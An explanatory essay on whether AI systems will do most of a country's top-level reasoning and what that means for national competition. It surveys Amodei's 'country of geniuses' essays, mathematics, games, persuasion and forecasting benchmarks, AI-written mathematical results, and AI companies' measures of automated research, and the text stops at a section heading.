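# Whether AI will do most of a country's best reasoning, and what that would mean for competition between countries

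## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Some developers and researchers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI systems to do a society's best reasoning, which a small number of highly able people have done so far. This top-level reasoning is work on problems that only the most able specialists in a field could solve without AI, such as an open conjecture in mathematics or the design of a drug for an untreatable disease. If AI systems do take on this work, a country's standing in science, industry and defence will depend less on the gifted people it educates or attracts and more on the AI systems it can build, run or buy.

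The best-known version of the idea comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, described a future system that he called "powerful AI" and summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition has six parts:

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has proved and write extremely good novels.
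- It can do what a person working remotely does through a computer, and do it better than the most capable people: browse, talk, watch video, order materials, direct experiments, take instructions and give them.
- It works alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
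- The hardware that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups of them specialised for particular work.

Amodei repeated this definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which shifted from the benefits of such a system to its dangers. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a literal country of, say, 50 million geniuses is about to appear. The headline of *Fortune*'s report, *Country of geniuses in a data center* by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), presented that thought experiment as a forecast about every AI cluster. Amodei made the link to competition between states explicit in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI of this kind would probably be "the dominant source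 of military and economic power for any nation".

Amodei expects this mainly because of scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He says the improvement covers essentially every cognitive skill that researchers can measure. That leaves out skills such as choosing a fruitful research question or a sound foreign policy, for which nobody has an agreed test. He gives a second reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because it helps to build its own successors.

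Amodei has given only loose dates for powerful AI. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one to two years away. Both times he added that it could take much longer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from November, says that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", which is a much weaker claim than that the country of geniuses has arrived. Amodei has inside knowledge of these systems, but he also sells them. He now argues for slowing their development, which makes the claim harder to dismiss as advertising but doesn't show that it is true.

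### Models, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, many chips work together to adjust the numbers so that the outputs improve on huge quantities of text and on practice tasks. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then pays for inference every time somebody uses it.

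Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and developers measure and charge for a model's work by the token. Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation done on them. Training and inference both use it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model can lose the label within months as better ones appear.

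These terms explain why Amodei's definition includes millions of copies. A country needs decades to raise and educate an outstanding scientist, who can then work on only one problem at a time. Once a model has been trained, its owner can run as many copies as the available compute allows, including on the chips used to train it. The number of "geniuses" a country has would then depend largely on how much inference it can run.

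### Peak, volume and weight

In the phrase "country of geniuses," "geniuses" refers to quality and "country" to numbers, and readers tend to notice one or the other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained the phrase as machines with Nobel-winning genius in fields such as chemistry and engineering. A day later, Quiroz-Gutierrez stressed the millions of copies running at superhuman speed. The claim that AI will do most of a country's best reasoning contains three separate claims.

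Peak is the claim that AI gives the best available answers to the hardest problems. It has to be judged field by field, because a model might outdo every living number theorist and still give worse advice about surgery than a good surgeon.

The volume claim is that AI does most of a country's expert-level reasoning by quantity. This is hard to check because the answer depends on the unit. Counting tokens gives too much weight to long-winded models. Counting the hours a specialist would have needed is fairer, but AI's share could then pass one half without any drop in human reasoning. This could happen if specialists did as much as they did last year while models answered a large number of expert-level questions that nobody would have paid a specialist to answer.

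Weight is the claim that important decisions rest on AI's reasoning. (It is unrelated to a model's "weights", which are the numbers inside it.) A minister's signature on the final document is poor evidence of whether a decision rests on AI's reasoning. A workable test is whether a different answer from the model would have changed the decision, and whether anyone worked through the problem independently.

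Amodei's definition covers peak, in the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, and volume, in the millions of copies, but not weight. A system could meet all six conditions while every cabinet and company board went on deciding as before. Amodei takes up weight in later essays, where he imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI adviser on diplomacy and military strategy, and asks for extreme care over such uses because they could give very few people very great power. A further step would be what people in the field call handover, the deliberate transfer of control over the future to AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *AI #197* (December 2026) that many people in that debate reject handover, and that many also expect strong pressure towards it.

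### One drug programme, three outcomes

A company developing a drug for a brain disease has to choose a target, the molecule in the body that the drug will act on. It then has to design compounds that reach the target, check them for toxicity, set doses, run trials in people and satisfy a regulator. AI could contribute to such a programme in quite different ways.

Suppose the company's scientists ask a frontier model only which target to pursue, and get a better answer than any specialist could have given. People do everything else. Peak holds, at least for that question, but volume doesn't, because the model did a few minutes' work in a programme that occupies hundreds of people for years. Weight may fail too, since the directors might consider the model's suggestion alongside five others and reject it because a rival firm already holds the patents.

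A second company is an example of volume without peak or weight. It uses models to read the literature, write the analysis code, draft the trial plans and go through the toxicity data. The models do most of the expert-level work, measured in hours. But each piece is about as good as a competent specialist's, one of the company's own chemists came up with the idea behind the drug, and she and her colleagues decide when to go ahead.

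AI could carry a great deal of weight in a country's decisions while doing little reasoning and without ever becoming brilliant, because it is cheap and quick and an institution has agreed to accept its answers. For example, Amodei proposes that drug regulators start setting standards for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, so that companies could skip some animal tests. If a regulator agreed, and a model no better than an ordinary toxicologist cleared a compound for its first trial in people, lives would depend on a few seconds of average reasoning.

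Even peak, volume and weight together would not produce the drug overnight. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Each can be a bottleneck, an input that limits total output however much there is of the others. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. In drug development, the bottlenecks are cells, animals and patients, which respond at their own pace, and the regulatory process, which he says typically takes seven to eight years in both the United States and the European Union.

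Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and his argument depends on peak ability. By his estimate, a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, from which he infers that skill is scarcer than experimental time. That inference is shaky because a scientist who has made one great discovery also gets the best laboratory and the best students, which could also explain her later discoveries. His example of CRISPR, a method for editing genes, supports the argument better. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial defence system since the 1980s, but by his account they took another 25 years to see that it could be used as a general editing tool. A better reasoner might have seen this sooner, though it is a single case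 that he picked with hindsight.

### Whose reasoning is it?

It is usually easy to tell which country a person's reasoning belongs to. A chemist lives in one country, usually works and pays tax there, and takes her ability with her if she emigrates. An AI system, however, can run in one country, belong to a company in a second and serve users in a third.

Suppose a hospital in Kenya puts a difficult case to a model that belongs to an American company and runs in a data centre in Norway. Norway's government could tax the data centre, cut its power or, in an extreme case, seize it. The company decides who may use the model, at what price and with what restrictions, and it is subject to American law. Kenya gets the diagnosis but has no say over whether the service will still be available next month. Each of the three countries could therefore describe the reasoning as partly its own.

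Amodei separates some of these roles when he ranks the actors who might misuse powerful AI. Some countries have large data centres but no company that builds frontier models. They can run frontier AI at scale, and their governments could seize the data centres, but neither lets them develop the next model. AI companies control data centres, train the models and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Five months later, however, Amodei writes of a nation that "possesses" powerful AI facing one without it, as though running, owning and using AI always went together.

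The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone with enough chips can run it. If the Kenyan hospital had downloaded one and run it on local machines, the system would be in Kenya and serve Kenya, and the developer could not take the copy back. The hospital would still depend on suppliers abroad for the next version and for the chips.

Economists have long faced a similar problem with foreign-owned factories. Gross domestic product counts what a country produces inside its borders, whoever owns the factories, while gross national income counts what its residents earn, wherever they earn it. Countries' ranks in AI reasoning would also depend on whether it was counted by the location of the chips, the owners or the users, and the proposed national measures of AI output have to choose among these. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay,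 finds talk of "leading" in AI similarly vague. He asks on which capabilities a country leads, by how much and for how long, and why anyone should assume that the country would still control a system powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Tests that compare models with the best people give evidence about peak, but only for problems whose answers someone can check. Records of real research and engineering are more informative because they show whether an answer held up in a laboratory or when an expert read it, though people report successes more readily than failures. Forecasts and surveys show what informed people expect and how much they disagree, but not whether they are right.

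The chips in a country limit how much inference can happen there, and usage data give an idea of how much inference people actually request and which countries they live in. These counts help measure the volume of reasoning, but not its quality.

Weight is the hardest of the three to observe, since organisations rarely record what persuaded them. The best evidence may come from cases where a company or government cuts off access to a model, because whatever stops working depended on it.

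We need further steps to get from any of this to conclusions about national advantage. Economists can use a model to work out who gains under stated assumptions, but the answer is only as good as those assumptions. There are historical cases of countries gaining or losing talented people, but those people couldn't be copied, as AI can. Strategic arguments about rivalry between states are useful mainly for showing which conclusions depend on which premises, and many of those conclusions depend on the premise that the same country hosts, owns and uses the AI.

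## Tests that set AI against the best people

Researchers usually test peak ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that they give to each model. A comparison with people is fair if both sides have similar time, tools and money, and if someone other than the model's developer marks the answers. Very few benchmarks meet all these conditions. The best-known benchmarks are in mathematics, where marking is easiest.

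### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems and now has 43. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 量子位. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own speciality, then condensed it into a question whose answer a computer can check.

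In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI. It also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning the best scores are too high to tell strong models apart. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

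The human side of the comparison is only an estimate. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that a typical FrontierMath problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest several days. Epoch also announced a contest to measure how people do on FrontierMath, but it offered participants 4.5 hours (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath competition*), which is less than some single problems take. The tools are roughly equal, since both a model and a mathematician could run computer code while working. The comparison favors AI most on breadth, because a specialist in number theory might get nowhere with a topology problem, while Astra had to handle every field on the list.

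OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which makes its models' scores on the test harder to trust. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* disclosed that the company had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 and 50% of the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. These results are reassuring, though Epoch made both comparisons before OpenAI released Astra.

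Timed competitions allow a more direct comparison, because people and AI work on the same new problems under the same time limit. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. That was just enough for a gold medal, and several contestants did better. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI asked former medallists to mark its answers. Two months later OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems from the world final of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Neither company said how much compute it had used. The human contestants were also students, so these results are weak evidence of how AI compares with the leading specialists in a field.

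### Problems that nobody had solved

A benchmark with an answer key can't show that AI outdoes every living mathematician, since at least one mathematician has already solved each problem. Epoch's next test avoids this limit by using unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website of problems that Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed or popularised. In August 2026 he picked 68 of the site's open conjectures, choosing those that looked hardest and most interesting. He included only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

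A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to take the developer's word for the result. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of compute, 72 hours and no internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

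Within about two weeks, Astra got nearly full marks on one set of research-level problems and 3% on another. It was also able to spend more than Epoch intended, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch metered its spending at the rates of an older, cheaper model (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each.

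Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought Astra's total to five conjectures solved for a little over $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solution, perhaps what a university pays a junior researcher for a year. One of the five dated from 1931, and Erdős had called it perhaps his first serious problem. Astra disproved another in all six attempts. The 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Astra's success seems to depend much more on the problem than on luck, although it solved two of the five conjectures in only one attempt out of three.

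These scores probably understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in a plane, with an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean.

Controlled runs like this are still better evidence than announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a sceptical essay about the distance problem, adds that a company might have searched through many open problems until its model solved one. To show that a new model is better, somebody has to try the older models on the same problem. Epoch did that, and the older models scored zero.

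Every conjecture on Bloom's list was open, so mathematicians automatically started with a score of zero, however good they are. Nobody gave 68 specialists $300 and three days each to work on the conjectures. In this test, AI sometimes succeeded where decades of human effort had failed, which is strong evidence of peak ability on those particular problems. But the results can't show how often people solve problems that AI can't, because Bloom left out every problem that people had already solved.

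The number of solutions has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as resolved by 29 October. That count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, but OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs settled many of the 17 at once. Epoch doesn't count outside results towards any model's score. We don't know what OpenAI spent or how often it failed, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from bigger budgets.

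### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model handles an unfamiliar task without help. It is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, so beating them is not evidence of genius. Failure does matter, because a system that can't learn a game ordinary people pick up in minutes could hardly replace a country's best reasoners.

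In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported two very different scores for Astra, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

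The lower score is better for comparing one developer's model with another's. The higher one seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. The human players had no scratch pad. They were far cheaper, however: ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

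### Persuasion and forecasting

Researchers can measure whether a political argument changed someone's mind, even though nobody can mark the argument right or wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and registered their plans in advance. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and none lists an AI developer as an employer.

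In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

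The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made little difference. In the first experiment, the AI had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when it had to write at human length and speed.

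Whether the contest was fair therefore depends on the question. The AI's win matters to a political campaign whatever the reason for it, because the campaign wants votes and can use the AI at full speed. The tie is more relevant to whether AI reasons better than the best debaters. The format probably hurt the debaters too, since their sport consists of speeches in front of judges. A message that moves opinion further also isn't necessarily truer or better argued.

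Forecasting ability can be tested more strictly, because events eventually show who was right. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found that AI matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own benchmark. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning bot, and he says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

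Neither result proves that AI is the better forecaster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that "level" here means the institute found no statistically reliable difference. Its author works with an AI forecasting company, yet he compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. Cup entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions extend only about four months ahead. Good forecasters also use AI for their research, so it is hard to say what a purely human score would be.

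A forecast from a team of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. That difference may matter more than a small gap in accuracy for questions that a government would otherwise not pay anyone to answer.

### From a test score to a share of reasoning

Even if AI won every contest of this kind, that wouldn't show that it did most of a country's best reasoning, or even that it could, because somebody else had chosen the problem in each test. Tier 4's question writers spent weeks finding a question that was hard, interesting and possible to check, and Bloom used years of familiarity with Erdős's problems to pick his 68. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements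 of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them" (a lemma is an intermediate result in a larger proof).

The tests also cover a biased selection of abilities. Mathematics has right and wrong answers, so models can learn from their mistakes, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes. Developers can therefore best train AI in the subjects where researchers can best measure it. Persuasion and forecasting are less clear-cut, but researchers can still score them. Researchers have no comparable score for choosing a research question or a foreign policy, because the results may take decades to appear and nobody can observe what a different choice would have led to.

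Even closely related abilities don't always improve together. Governments often need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if they cut police budgets. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI matches top superforecasters on ordinary questions but is probably still worse than them at conditional forecasts.

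People who expect AI to take over top-level reasoning can fairly reply that sceptics keep pointing to tests, such as Tier 4, that AI then passes. 量子位 recalls that Tao expected AI to need several years to pass even the easier Tier 3, and that Epoch once wrote that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. AI passed Tier 4 in 14 months. Progress at a single company could be even faster. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026), and its Fable 5 reached 88% in June.

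| Version of Tier 4 | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 量子位 |
| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Original | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | The Decoder |
| Corrected, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | The Decoder |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 量子位 |

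The jump in the middle of the table is partly due to changes in the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 faulty Tier 4 problems and removed seven others. Before then, a model that answered a faulty problem correctly might have got no credit. But scores also rose steeply both before and after the correction. ARC Prize made a similar misjudgement about its own games when it expected that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI.

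This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will fail a particular test for years. It is much weaker evidence that AI will soon do the reasoning that nobody has managed to test, because every benchmark AI has beaten had scorable answers or outcomes. Researchers are trying to score harder kinds of judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results, which no government can do with a real policy.

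## What AI has contributed to real research and engineering

Benchmarks have criteria for success that are set in advance, but in real research experts have to work out whether a result is true, whether it is new and who deserves credit, which can take years. Mathematics offers the best evidence on AI's peak ability, because AI has produced hundreds of mathematical results since summer 2026 and computers can check some of the proofs.

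### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, in fields from algebra and geometry to logic and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to published results.

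The average result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service that OpenAI sells to the public. That figure seems to cover only the successes. If the failures took about as long, OpenAI used the equivalent of roughly 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per family of results, which is less than a working week. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, an AI system that works through a task by itself. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports the same.

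Some of the problems were famous. One result concerns multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, which takes up much of the world's computing. The work grows as a power of the matrices' width, and the new proof puts that power at no more than 2.25, down from the previous record of about 2.37. For very large matrices, doubling the width would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who found this result particularly amazing, and another commentator who says that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. The manuscripts also claim a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of what computers can calculate efficiently. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had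 known her.

Only 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, came with a computer-checkable proof in Lean, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported at the time. By late November, OpenAI's repository listed Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean proofs, which probably explains the rise, though the two figures may not count the same things. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

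### What mathematicians have found so far

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The mistake broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the mistake, but Infobae's November report credits outside experts.

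Only 17 of the 722 manuscripts are known to be faulty, but not all of them have been read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. thezvi is more confident, arguing that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now if the model's checking were poor. That argument is good for the famous results but weaker for a 100-page proof in a narrow speciality that few people can follow and nobody is in a hurry to read.

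Even specialists find some of the papers hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI junk and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed one improvement, which was that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

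Citation matters because a correct proof may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had actually found existing papers that Thomas Bloom had missed when he listed the problems as open (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). In August 2026 OpenAI published ten further results. Experts who read the paper said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing them properly, Scientific American reported. Lean would not have caught either problem, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

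Human experts have examined one of the October results, on the Riemann hypothesis, especially closely. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. If it is true, all the important points where the function equals zero, called zeros, lie on the line where a coordinate called the real part is exactly 1/2. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a region near real part 1 that narrowed further up the plane. OpenAI claims in one manuscript that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, and in another makes the weaker claim for 11/12. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who did this would instantly have won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics (quoted in Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

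Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 proof was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. A week later, according to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), nobody had reported a completed peer review of both manuscripts. The proof isn't typical of the release. For this problem, OpenAI departed from its usual procedure, people edited the 11/12 version to make it readable, and the argument uses techniques that Dunn had developed with a colleague.

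OpenAI has withheld much of what outsiders would need to judge the model rather than the proofs. It hasn't released the prompts, the compute used for each problem or the list of problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland says people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can reproduce the results. A country that wants to know what it could get by buying such a system needs to know about the failures as much as the successes.

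### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

A month earlier, OpenAI had made its most famous mathematical claim, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow could break down into a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

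The institute's official version of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles it. Two say that the flow always stays smooth, and two say that it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims both breakdown statements. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The fluid's energy stays finite throughout. Keeping the force smooth while the speed grows without limit is difficult because huge terms in the equations must cancel almost exactly. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences.

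This was a far bigger effort than three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 10,000 agents worked together on the successful attempt and had a proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

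OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They gave competing versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. When one group solved a related question about fluids without friction, the staff judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the open problems and moved agents to it from the other problems. They collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The model produced the proof, but people still did some of the work that benchmarks leave out, such as deciding which problem was ready to be solved.

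Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said on 20 November that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the full Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. He suggested directions while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library confirmed that the whole proof passed the checks, relied on no extra assumptions and proved a statement that really was the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

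This is the strongest evidence so far for peak ability in mathematics, but Alessandro Maria Masullo may have done the same thing without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he had shared parts of a proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they are still working through his 900-page draft. If his proof holds up, the best human mathematician on this problem was about level with the best AI, though he would have taken much longer than six weeks.

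Neither Millennium result has official recognition yet. The Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize (TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*). OpenAI says it won't claim the prize money.

### How AI companies measure AI's share of their own research

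AI's contributions to AI research matter more to the argument about national advantage than its contributions to number theory, because a country whose models speed up the development of better models could get increasingly far ahead of others. The best-known figures on these contributions to AI research come from the AI companies themselves.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading work that reaches the level Anthropic labels AL4, at which people still supervise it. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

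A model may misjudge how much a person contributed, particularly if the decisive contribution was a spoken remark that left no trace in the files. Such errors probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the rating method also changed. The meaning of the figure is less certain because it measures volume. It could rise quickly if Claude took over many routine experiments while people kept the few decisions that determine whether a research programme succeeds.

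In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be very useful, but a company couldn't yet leave it to do research alone for a week.

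Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an independent check, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the two results and rejected both. The team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

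Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. The judges may have favoured their own approach to a question they had spent months on, but they knew the questions better than anyone else and had no AI model to sell. Their verdict is consistent with Anthropic's 26%, because much of AI research is engineering, which the agents could do. It suggests that an agent can complete every step of a project and still not produce a paper that an expert would accept.

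### Who made the discovery?

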